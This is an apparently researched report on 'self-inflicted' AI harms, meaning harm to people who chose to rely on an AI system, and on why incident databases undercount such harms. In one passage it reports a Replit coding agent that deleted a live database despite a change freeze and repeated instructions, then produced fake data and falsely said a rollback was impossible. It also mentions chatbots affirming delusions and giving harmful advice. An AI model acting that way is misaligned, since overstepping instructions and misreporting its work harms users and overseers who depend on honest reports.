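# Self-inflicted AI harms and why incident records miss them

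## What self-inflicted AI harm is and how AI incidents are recorded

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, it can harm the person using it or somebody else. For example, a man with a rash might ask a chatbot what to put on it, follow the answer and burn his skin. A delivery company's self-driving van might hit and injure a woman crossing the road. An AI system played a part in both injuries, but only the man was using the system involved.

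The man's burn is a self-inflicted AI harm, meaning harm that falls mostly on the person who chose to rely on an AI system. The woman's injury is a third-party harm, because she had not chosen to use the system. A relying user is anyone who acts on a system's output or lets the system act for them. Examples include a patient who follows a chatbot's advice and a programmer who gives an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) free access to a company's servers.

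Much of the public evidence about AI failures is in incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports. A burn like the man's might never reach one, but self-inflicted harms may not be scarce there, since a few have drawn heavy press coverage. It is hard to tell how common they are in these databases, partly because one of the main ones, the AI Incident Database (AIID), has no field that identifies such cases.

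### Who relied and who bore the damage

A harm is self-inflicted if the person who chose to rely on the AI system also bore most of the damage. This definition is enough to classify most cases, but many events hurt more than one person, and classifying those takes some judgement.

In 2023 a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline, used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for research and presented the court with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 541*, lists three harmed parties: the lawyers Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, and their client, Roberto Mata. Mata had not chosen to rely on ChatGPT, so any harm to him was third-party harm. But the court fined the lawyers and dozens of news reports covered their embarrassment, so most of the visible harm fell on the side that had relied on the tool. The division of harm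 is less clear in a Colorado case, *Incident 615*, where the attorney faced legal repercussions but the client also lost a motion because of invented citations.

The difficulty mostly disappears when the litigant has no lawyer. In the database's *Incident 709*, a self-represented litigant in a Manchester civil case gave the court one invented case and fictitious excerpts from three real ones, all from ChatGPT. The judge found the error inadvertent and imposed no penalty. The harm was slight and fell largely on the person who had used ChatGPT.

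Cars raise a similar problem. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (the database's *Incident 230*). In California, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a pickup and killed a fifteen-year-old who was not in the Tesla (*Incident 105*). Only the driver's death is self-inflicted in the sense used here. Michael Brooks of the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety made the same distinction in Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022), singling out victims outside the cars, people "who had no choice in the matter".

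Passengers are harder to classify. Someone who accepts a lift has chosen the driver and may not know that Autopilot is on, so an injury to that passenger is third-party harm. But a passenger in a driverless taxi is a relying user, because they chose the system when they ordered the ride, even though they don't drive.

When a person dies by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, the AIID's editors list both the user and the bereaved family as harmed, as they did in *Incident 1192* and *Incident 1387*. The case counts as self-inflicted AI harm because the user, who died, bore most of the damage. The family's loss, though grave, is third-party harm. The word "chose" is a strained fit here, since the harmed parties in *Incident 1192* include the classes "Minors" and "Vulnerable chatbot users", and a teenager in distress does not weigh up a product the way a lawyer can. The test is only whether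 the person took up the system themselves. A stricter test that excluded anyone with impaired judgement would require findings about a person's state of mind, which news reports can rarely provide.

Some events include both self-inflicted harm and harm to others. In August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found a man and his 83-year-old mother dead in a murder-suicide, after months in which ChatGPT had allegedly affirmed his delusions (*Incident 1204*). Only the son had used the chatbot. It makes little sense to ask which death was the larger share of the damage, so the sensible approach here is to classify the harm to each person separately, which gives one harm of each type.

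### Malicious use, imposed systems and blame

A fraudster who clones a voice to extract money also chooses an AI system, but the victim loses the money. The second question of the test rules out this kind of malicious use. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws a related distinction based on AIID reports. It divides the routes to harm into intentional ones (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm"). Self-inflicted harm is almost always unintentional, since the relying user wanted help. But much third-party harm is unintentional too, including the van collision in the opening example, so intent cannot replace the question of who relied on the AI system.

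The first question rules out harm from a system that the injured person never chose. The standard example is a face-recognition match that leads police to arrest an innocent person. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists this as one of three examples of an incident, along with a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash. All three mostly concern outsiders. Employees required to use an AI tool at work fall somewhere in between. The less freedom they have to refuse, the weaker the case for calling the harm self-inflicted.

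In this report, "self-inflicted" describes who acted and who was hurt without assigning blame, although the word usually implies fault. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions to leave things alone, and then produced fake data. The case fits the definition because Lemkin chose the tool and his company bore much of the loss, but it would be odd to blame him for it.

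A company can be found partly at fault for a harm even when the user admits a mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla drivers* page includes a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla with Autopilot reportedly engaged struck a parked car, killing one bystander and seriously injuring another. The driver admitted being distracted, but in 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, on claims of defective design and failure to warn. Tesla disputed liability and said it would appeal. Because the victims were bystanders, the case does not directly establish what a developer owes its own users.

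### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports. By October 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,780. Anyone may submit a report, and people are invited to do so when in doubt. In practice, the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, does a great deal of the work. The site credits him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named contributor.

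The current rules date from October 1, 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The process begins with a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, which a contributor enters as a report. An editor then checks whether the database already holds the event. If it does, the report joins the existing entry. If not, the editor opens a new incident ID, which is the database's own short account of what happened, with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and four fields:

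- the alleged developer, who built or supplied the system;
- the alleged deployer, who "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" it;
- the harmed or nearly harmed parties;
- the implicated systems, meaning the products or types of system involved.

The wording for the deployer matters, because it is wide enough to take in a private person typing a question into a chatbot.

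To qualify, a submission must describe a specific event in which an identifiable AI system played a causal role in harm or credible near harm, and it must provide adequate evidence. Editors judge the causal role with a but-for test, considering whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause, so a user's own decision to act on bad advice does not disqualify a case. Atherton and McGregor note that responsibility may be spread across developers, deployers, institutions and users.

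The harm must also be more than "ordinary friction". An annoyed user or a chatbot outage does not count unless it has significant consequences. Atherton and McGregor say a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue" (a hazard that has not yet caused an event) or a product error. An invented legal citation becomes an incident once it goes into a court filing, but normally not if somebody corrects it in a private draft. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system stopped the damage, such as a bank employee interrupting a transfer to a scammer.

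None of these rules excludes self-inflicted harm. For chatbots, the guide lists reliance among the signs editors should look for. The AI Incident Database includes, for example, *Incident 1166*, in which a 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. If cases like his are missing from the database, the definition is not the main reason, though the friction threshold will exclude many small losses. An earlier AI Incident Database discussion of its definitions explains that inclusion depends mostly on whether someone alleges a qualifying harm.

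One entry can also cover more than one event. Editors may group a distinct event under an earlier incident as a "variant" if the same system did similar harm for similar reasons. Unlike other incidents, variants need no report from outside the database. Paeth and colleagues had in mind systems with millions of users, where even a low rate of false answers could affect thousands of people in nearly the same way.

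### Finding the relying user in an entry

The guide provides no field or tag for marking entries in which the deployer and the harmed party are the same person. The closest options are classes of harmed people, such as "AI coding assistant users" and "chatbot users", which editors can add to the harmed-party field. A researcher might instead search for entries with the same name in both fields, but in a handful of entries, that search gives mixed results.

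| Entry | Who relied on the system | Deployer field | Harmed-party field | Would a name match work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 709, Manchester court | The litigant | The litigant | The litigant, the court system, the public | Yes |
| Incident 541, *Mata v. Avianca* | The lawyers | Both lawyers | Both lawyers, their client | Yes |
| Incident 1204, Greenwich deaths | The son | The son | The son, under another form of his name, and his mother | Only by eye |
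| Incident 1166, bromide poisoning | The patient | OpenAI and ChatGPT | The patient, ChatGPT users | No |
| Incident 1152, deleted database | Jason Lemkin | Replit and its products | Lemkin, SaaStr, its end users, other developers | No |
| Incident 230, Florida crash | The driver | Tesla | The driver, "Tesla user" | No |

Under the guide's definition, the patient, Lemkin and the Florida driver could all have been listed as deployers because they "intentionally used" the system, but editors listed the company instead. Practice varies even for a single product, since other crash entries list "Tesla drivers" as deployers. The search can also return false matches when different people share a label. In a Pennsylvania school case, the AI Incident Database lists "Minors" as both deployers and harmed parties because some students allegedly made sexualized deepfake images of others.

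Labels from outside the guide do not reliably identify self-inflicted harms either. *How is AI harming us?* describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to sort about 1,600 AIID incidents by type of risk. One of its categories is "Overreliance and unsafe use". Overreliance means acting on AI output more than its accuracy warrants, and it is a common route to self-inflicted harm. The Greenwich entry carries that label, but the bromide, Manchester and *Mata* entries are labelled "False or misleading information", and the Replit entry is labelled "Lack of capability or robustness". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* use CSET's harm taxonomy, which human annotators apply. The charts include a level of autonomy at which a person actively chooses to follow the system's suggestion, but no chart there covers whether that person was the one harmed. Anyone who wants to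 count self-inflicted harms in the AIID has to read the entries and decide case by case.

### The other two collections

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository indexes similar public reports but also covers controversies and automated systems that are not AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which differs from the AIID mainly in using software instead of editors to pick and describe events.

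The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. A model then uses three of the articles to write the summary and fill in details such as the affected stakeholders. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that could plausibly have led to such harm as a hazard, whereas the AIID counts near harms as incidents. Neither definition excludes harm to users.

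Automation can make incident records less accurate. The generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes "permanent data loss" to the agent. But in the AIID's account of the same event, recovery was only delayed, because the agent had wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

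## Who is harmed according to the incident databases

The databases do not mark self-inflicted harm, so researchers have had to classify the victims on their own, and their results conflict. One study of generative AI found that most incidents harm people who never used the system, while an earlier study of AI in general found that most harm the user. A count covering the whole AIID falls in between. All three count "users" or a similar group, which is broader than the group of people harmed by their own reliance on a system.

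### Users and the public in the AIID

The broadest count covers every incident in the AIID on March 10, 2025. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, went through the descriptions and lists of harmed parties for all 962 incidents and worked out eight groups of victims as they went. Two of the authors did the labelling and cross-checked it for consistency. Three of the groups matter most here:

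- users, meaning people harmed as direct users of AI software or hardware;
- participants, who met the AI only because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job;
- the public, meaning people harmed during ordinary activities they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital.

The public was harmed most often, in 39% of incidents, followed by users (35%) and vulnerable individuals, such as children or poor people (34%). An incident can carry several labels, so these shares overlap and don't show how many incidents harmed users alone. Still, users were harmed in roughly 340 of the 962 incidents, a large part of the AIID, though other harms may be missing from it.

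Incidents harmed users especially often when a large technology company both built and ran the system, with 76% of these incidents doing so. Richards and colleagues describe a group of 174 such incidents, which they divide broadly into social media cases and 41 Tesla crashes.

### Generative AI and the opposite result

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied only systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They combined the AIID with the AIAAIC repository and manually selected 499 incidents in which such a system was at fault. They excluded the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion.

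The main division is between those who directly and intentionally interact with a system and those who do not. The first group consists of individual users, organisations that use the system, and its developers or deployers. The second consists of outside individuals and organisations, communities, and society at large. The overwhelming majority of incidents harmed the second group. The most common type was harm to autonomy, often through impersonation, and it fell on the second group in all but one case. Only reputational harm tended to fall on those who had interacted with the system.

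An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), came to the opposite conclusion. It used large language models to classify 639 incident reports about AI of all kinds by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious.

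### Why the counts disagree

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to technology, arguing that generative AI harms different people from traditional AI, and in different ways. They also cite a 2024 study by Wiebke Hutiri and colleagues, in which most harms from speech generators fell on someone other than the user.

Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 generative AI incidents, far more than any other cause, and much of it involved deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people). A sample with many deepfakes will almost inevitably include many victims who had not interacted with the system. Only 56 incidents involved hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, but this was the failure that most often hurt people who had interacted with the system.

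The AI Incident Database (AIID) as a whole has moved in the same direction. An older set of risk labels on its site classifies 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional. In the current version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share is about half. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that malicious use is the largest category, that most of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The results are similar when the OECD's monitor is added. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases into 9,001 incidents and attributed 43% of them to malicious actors and misuse.

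So the share of incidents that harm users could fall from one year to the next even if just as many users were harmed. Editors' choices also add some noise. The AIID gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) notes that some came from editors working through older reporting or systematically collecting one kind of case, which produces pronounced clusters.

But the mix of systems cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the 962 incidents in the AIID count also cover AI of all kinds, and only 35% harmed users. If all 639 of Velázquez's incidents were among those 962, four in five harmed the person interacting with the system, and none of the other 323 harmed a user, users would still be among the victims in 53% of the 962. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers coded the cases.

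One likely source is the meaning of "interacting". A job applicant rejected by a screening program has interacted with AI in a loose sense, but did not choose to. Richards and colleagues put such people in a separate group, and Li and colleagues require the interaction to be intentional. If the language models in the 2024 study used a looser definition, they would have grouped many applicants, patients and suspects with people who chose to use AI.

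Recording rules also affect who appears as harmed. Li and colleagues recorded at most two harmed parties and two types of harm per incident. If there were more types of harm, they kept the most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the affected group. This favours harms to society over one user's embarrassment. Severity is also hard to judge. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incidents, and their agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

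Another of Li and colleagues' rules has the opposite effect. When a report did not make clear whether any harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether that was the wrong decision, but the researchers assumed it was and coded the incident as serious harm to the user.

Court filings with invented citations show how much coding can affect who is counted as harmed. *Mata v. Avianca* is mostly a self-inflicted harm, but Li and colleagues coded cases of this kind as harms to human rights and civil liberties, a category that mostly affected people who had not used the system. They also recorded the user's failure to check the output as a cause. Two careful studies can therefore classify the same event differently, one as harm to outsiders and the other as harm to the user.

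### What "user" covers

The category "user" also mixes people who relied on AI with people who only saw something unpleasant. In one of the user cases in the AIID count, an investigation found that TikTok's recommendation feed showed new users misleading content about the war in Ukraine within an hour. In another, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies. The users in both cases may not have acted on anything the system produced.

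The table applies the two published sets of definitions to some typical victims.

| Person or body harmed | Group in the AIID count | Group in the generative AI count | Self-inflicted harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice | User | Interacting | Yes |
| Company whose own coding agent deletes its data | Organisation, possibly also user | Interacting | Yes |
| Chatbot user who receives racist replies | User | Interacting | Not unless they act on them |
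| TikTok viewer shown false war stories | User | Usually outside the sample | Not unless they act on them |
| Job applicant rejected by screening software | Participant | Not interacting | No |
| Victim of a deepfake scam | Public | Not interacting | No |

The 35% figure therefore probably overstates self-inflicted harm in the AIID. The social media cases alone could account for a large part of it. The true share could still be higher than 35%, because some people and companies harmed by tools they chose may be labelled "employee" or "organisation" instead.

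The MIT category closest to self-inflicted harm is human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance. In the older batch of 988 incidents, the five largest categories account for 948, so human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms together have at most 40. The category misses cases such as the bromide poisoning, so this low count may understate how common overreliance is. The category may also be growing. TIME reported that human-computer interaction incidents, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell.

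The merged set of 9,001 incidents also cannot be used to identify users harmed by relying on an AI system, because Allmendinger and colleagues recorded whether the victim was an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but not whether the victim had used the system. They also follow the European Union's AI Act and do not count a private user as a deployer, though the AIID's editors may.

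### Incidents involving children

The same gap appears in the largest study of harm to children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,331 incidents involving people under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers coded each incident for one harm to an individual child, one wider harm to the population, and one main cause.

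Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Many of the victims had no contact with the AI system. In Almendralejo, Spain, for instance, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates.

In 146 incidents, or 11%, the main cause was overreliance or a misleadingly humanlike design. One was the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had spent months in a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. These incidents are the closest match in the data to self-inflicted harm, but they are only a rough guide. Jiao and colleagues also recorded 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm among the individual harms. Some of those children were presumably users too, even where the researchers named a different main cause.

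Jiao and colleagues did not code whether the harmed child was using the system, which they leave to future work. They also call their findings about causes provisional, because agreement between coders was only moderate. Their figures support the claim that children are often harmed by AI they never used, but cannot show how often AI harms children who do use it. Jiao and colleagues also expect slow harms, such as growing dependence, to be undercounted.

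### Do users really take little risk?

Based on their count, Li and colleagues suggest that people who choose generative AI can enjoy its benefits while exposing themselves "to relatively little risk", and that people who did not choose it suffer the vast majority of the harm. They consider this a breakdown of accountability, since those who benefit from a technology would normally accept its dangers too.

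Among publicly reported generative AI incidents, most victims are people other than the user, and malicious use is the most common cause. This is a good reason to take deepfakes and scams seriously. Estimating the risk to users from these findings requires two further inferences, and the incident data support neither.

The first concerns the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a harm which really occurred ends up in a given record. If this chance differs between users and outsiders, the recorded shares will be misleading. In symbols, let *U* and *O* be the true numbers of harms to users and to outsiders, and let *p* and *q* be their inclusion probabilities. Then:

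recorded user harms ÷ recorded outsider harms = (*U* × *p*) ÷ (*O* × *q*)

A hypothetical database lists 100 harms to users and 400 to outsiders. If the recording rates *p* and *q* are equal, outsiders suffer four-fifths of the harm. But if one in ten harms to outsiders is recorded and only one in a hundred harms to users, there were actually 4,000 harms to outsiders and 10,000 to users. The database could also overstate users' share of the harm if reporters are especially keen on stories about chatbot users. We can't tell from the recorded ratio which group suffers more without estimating *p* and *q*, which depend on the stages at which cases get lost between the event and the database.

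The second step concerns exposure, the number of people, conversations or uses in which the harm could have occurred. Ten thousand harmed users would be one in a thousand if ten million people used the system, and one in a hundred thousand if a billion did. Incident databases don't record exposure. Comparing users with outsiders would require exposure figures for both groups, and the groups overlap, since a regular chatbot user can also be the victim of a deepfake.

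Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that incident databases "may disguise the actual prevalence of harms" and that sensational, familiar subjects such as deepfake impersonation may be overreported. They also write that unsanctioned use of generative AI at work or in education "may be intentionally concealed and therefore infrequently reported", even if it is common. This last caveat applies directly to self-inflicted harm, since an employee who secretly relied on a chatbot and got a bad result has a reason to keep quiet.

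Li and colleagues' caveat about cumulative harm is an even stronger reason to doubt the inference that users suffer relatively little. Both of their source databases record single events, so harm that builds up gradually is unlikely to appear. They mention weakened critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, and say that such harms "may accrue largely to the end users of Generative AI". If so, the method leaves out a class of harm that falls mainly on users. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker has a similar limitation. Its *Harm Taxonomy* rates 13 types of harm, including psychological harm, but one incident at a time, so it does not capture diffuse harm that builds up across many incidents.

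### How companies respond to harmed users

Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get fuller responses to incidents than individual users do. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged news reports that contain a response to an incident. Richards and colleagues examined 163 such reports about 48 incidents. Only five met the database's definition of an official response from a developer or deployer. Most of the others contained indirect comments to journalists or reactions from victims, lawmakers and other third parties.

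The comparison between users and organisations uses only a small part of this material, the incidents in which the same company built and ran the system. Seven of these incidents harmed users and drew a response. In three, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, such as a statement acknowledging the problem or the temporary removal of a feature. For example, Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. When a Microsoft system harmed an organisation in a separate incident, the company opened an investigation within a month.

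That investigation involved the only organisational victim in the comparison. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations may have more power to demand an answer. This is plausible, but comparing one case with seven cannot separate the effect of the victim's status from the effects of other differences between the incidents.

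## Why harm to the user is less likely to be recorded

Incident databases miss many harms of every kind, so the question is whether harm to users is more likely than harm to other people to go unrecorded because of some step between the event and the database entry.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe that route as a funnel with six stages. To enter a database, a harm has to pass all of them:

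- detection: the harm occurs and somebody could notice it;
- attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure;
- recording: somebody creates a record of the harm, and the record survives;
- disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it;
- capture: the database picks up the report;
- scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues describe which harms tend to get through these stages, but they give no pass rates and do not compare users with other victims. A sudden, dramatic and clearly AI-related injury to an English-speaking person who has resources and speaks out is likely to be recorded, while a slow harm spread thinly over many people is unlikely to be. Their example of an unlikely case is a third-party harm, a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. So whether the victim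 was the user is only one of several things that affect the inclusion probability.

### Noticing the harm and connecting it to AI

Harm to users may be harder to detect than harm to third parties, though this is conjecture. If a woman follows a chatbot's advice to wait out a stomach pain, she may be the only person who knows about the advice. If her illness gets worse, she may never find out that earlier treatment would have helped. By contrast, when a self-driving van hits a pedestrian, passers-by see it. But many third-party harms are invisible too. A job applicant rejected by screening software may get a form letter and no hint that the software made a mistake.

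At the attribution stage, users have the advantage of usually knowing that they were using an AI system, while the job applicant may not know that one was involved. But the user's own decision comes between the system's output and the damage, so someone who copies a wrong formula from a chatbot into a company budget may blame his own carelessness and never think of the error as an AI failure.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon et al., 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients do not report side effects. These patients are a good comparison for users harmed by relying on AI, because in both cases the person who used the product is the person it hurt. The most common reason, found in ten of the studies, was ignorance. Patients did not recognise the reaction as a side effect, did not know they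 could report it, or did not know what a report required. The share of patients giving such reasons ranged from 11% to 73%.

There is less evidence that self-blame stops people from reporting. The researchers' checklist included fear and guilt, but neither was among the main reasons they found for not reporting side effects. Patients more often believed that only safe drugs reach the market, thought that reporting was too much work, or had already recovered. Guilt could still matter more for AI harms, because a side effect is rarely the patient's fault, while a lawyer who files citations invented by an AI has made a mistake.

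Third-party victims often cannot tell which AI system harmed them. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Scams on Facebook, for example, implicate its owner Meta, but news reports rarely identify the AI tool used to make them. The database still includes these cases, so a third-party harm can be recorded without a product name.

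### Records that only the user and the company hold

A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, which is better evidence than most accidents produce, but often only the user and the company have it, and the user may delete it. A street collision may leave a police report and a witness's video, so the record does not depend on either party to the crash.

The company has its own reasons not to describe the event as a harm. Sean McGregor, founder of the AIID, sets them out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), a post on the AIID blog. Companies understand their own failures best, and he had hoped they would contribute to a shared collection of incidents, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he hoped.

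McGregor attributes the underreporting to legal liability. A person who sues for damages has to show harm, and a court can order the company to hand over internal documents, so an honest internal account of what went wrong could become evidence against it. He notes that the risk is growing, since in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending.

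Companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, without labelling them as harms or incidents. Harm to users probably makes up much of this material, but outsiders cannot easily see it.

McGregor offers an informed argument but no measurements. Research on data breaches gives it some support. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers lead the response to cyberattacks partly because they can supposedly keep the resulting information confidential. According to The Stack's report on the study, investigators are often told to leave out remarks about best practice, and the secrecy makes it harder for companies to learn from attacks.

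Some evidence also suggests that companies rarely report AI incidents, even after the press has covered them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which companies must disclose risks that matter to investors. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Tesla's filings warned about overreliance on its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly didn't disclose the same type of risk for their chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms tend to appear in filings when somebody can impose costs on the company.

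Liability gives companies a reason to avoid recording harm to anyone, and none of this shows that they hide harm to users more than harm to others. The effect on incident records may still be larger for harm to users, because the company's logs are sometimes the only record besides the user's own, but this too is conjecture.

McGregor thinks governments would also struggle to fill the gap, since collecting data that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits is politically difficult. He advises them to start with AI security incidents, where there is more agreement, and broaden the collection later. If they did, they would probably record attacks and software vulnerabilities before cases of patients who followed bad advice.

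### Whether the user tells anyone

Users may keep quiet because they feel embarrassed or fear a penalty from an employer or a professional body. Li and colleagues made a similar point about people who hide their use of generative AI at work. The loss may also be too small to bother reporting, and there may be nobody obvious to sue.

Victims of consumer fraud rarely complain to an authority. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims complained to somebody other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. They complained to a government body in fewer than 3% of cases, or 4.8% if complaints to the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation, are included.

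Complaint rates varied by type of fraud. People billed for something they had never agreed to buy were the most likely to complain, at 61%. They resemble third-party victims, because they made no choice they could regret. But 58% of people who paid for a product that never arrived also complained, even though they had chosen to buy it, so having made a choice does not by itself stop victims from complaining. Both groups had losses that were easy to see and prove.

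Fewer than 20% of people who bought a fraudulent computer repair complained to anyone, and fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. A buyer who doesn't lose weight can't easily tell whether the product or the diet failed. Similarly, people who follow bad advice from a chatbot often can't tell whether the advice or something else caused the bad result.

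In other work by FTC economists, Raval examined four enforcement cases and found that each had several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. Grosz and Raval suggest that a consumer may gain little by complaining, even though complaints help others. A user who lost an afternoon to a chatbot's mistake would gain even less by reporting it.

Embarrassment is harder to document as a reason for not reporting harm. The consumer site Fraud.org states in its *Top Ten Scams Report* for 2021 that embarrassment keeps many fraud victims silent. But the report is based on 4,309 complaints, so it cannot measure why other victims did not report.

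Reporting is also poor in medicine, even though it has been official policy for decades and trained observers have a form to fill in and somewhere to send it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Most reports to these systems come from health professionals. Patients supplied only 9% in 2014, according to Costa and colleagues.

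These figures do not apply directly to AI. Fraud victims have a culprit to accuse, which many chatbot users lack. The drug systems collect reports from doctors, while AI incident databases depend mostly on the press. More importantly, neither body of research compares users with third parties. Both make it plausible that incident databases miss well over nine in ten self-inflicted harms, but the same could be true of third-party harms.

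We have only rough evidence for AI itself. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received over about a year, which the outlet obtained in 2025 through a public-records request. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. Some complaints concerned subscriptions or fake websites. One person had burned their skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine. A mother in Utah wrote on behalf of her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, and said she could not find a contact number for OpenAI. The complaints do not give a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many Americans ChatGPT harmed that year, but it's hard to believe that they cover more than a small part of the harm.

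### From a report to an entry

At the capture stage, news value probably matters more than who was harmed. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit a case because they happened to read an article about it. The OECD's monitor also starts from news reports. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of those.

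Because incident records depend on the press, they also seldom include victims' own accounts. Jiao and colleagues found no child's own account among the 1,331 incidents involving children that they studied. Every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. A user who tells nobody about the harm has no such intermediary. But once a journalist has reported it, there is no clear reason why contributors would submit harm to a user less often than harm to someone else.

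Scope is the only stage with published rules. The AIID's rule against "ordinary friction" will exclude more harms to users than to third parties if small losses are more common among users, but nobody has shown that they are.

Official records can miss most injuries because of how they define an accident. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* (Elvik, 2019) describes a count of injured pedestrians at Oslo's emergency clinic in 2016. Traffic crashes had injured 200 of them, and falls had injured 6,109. Norway's official accident statistics do not include falls, so they would leave out about 97% of these injuries even if every traffic crash were reported.

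### A comparison from cycling

Bicycle crashes offer a direct comparison between harms with and without another party. A cyclist who hits a car, unlike one who skids on gravel, has somebody to exchange details with and perhaps to blame.

Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga (2013), in *Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists*, asked New Zealand cyclists about their crashes in the previous year. The cyclists described 784 crashes, including 140 collisions with a motor vehicle. They said 46 of these collisions (33%) had been reported to the police, compared with five of the other 644 crashes (less than 1%). The police were therefore about forty times as likely to hear of a crash if it involved a motor vehicle.

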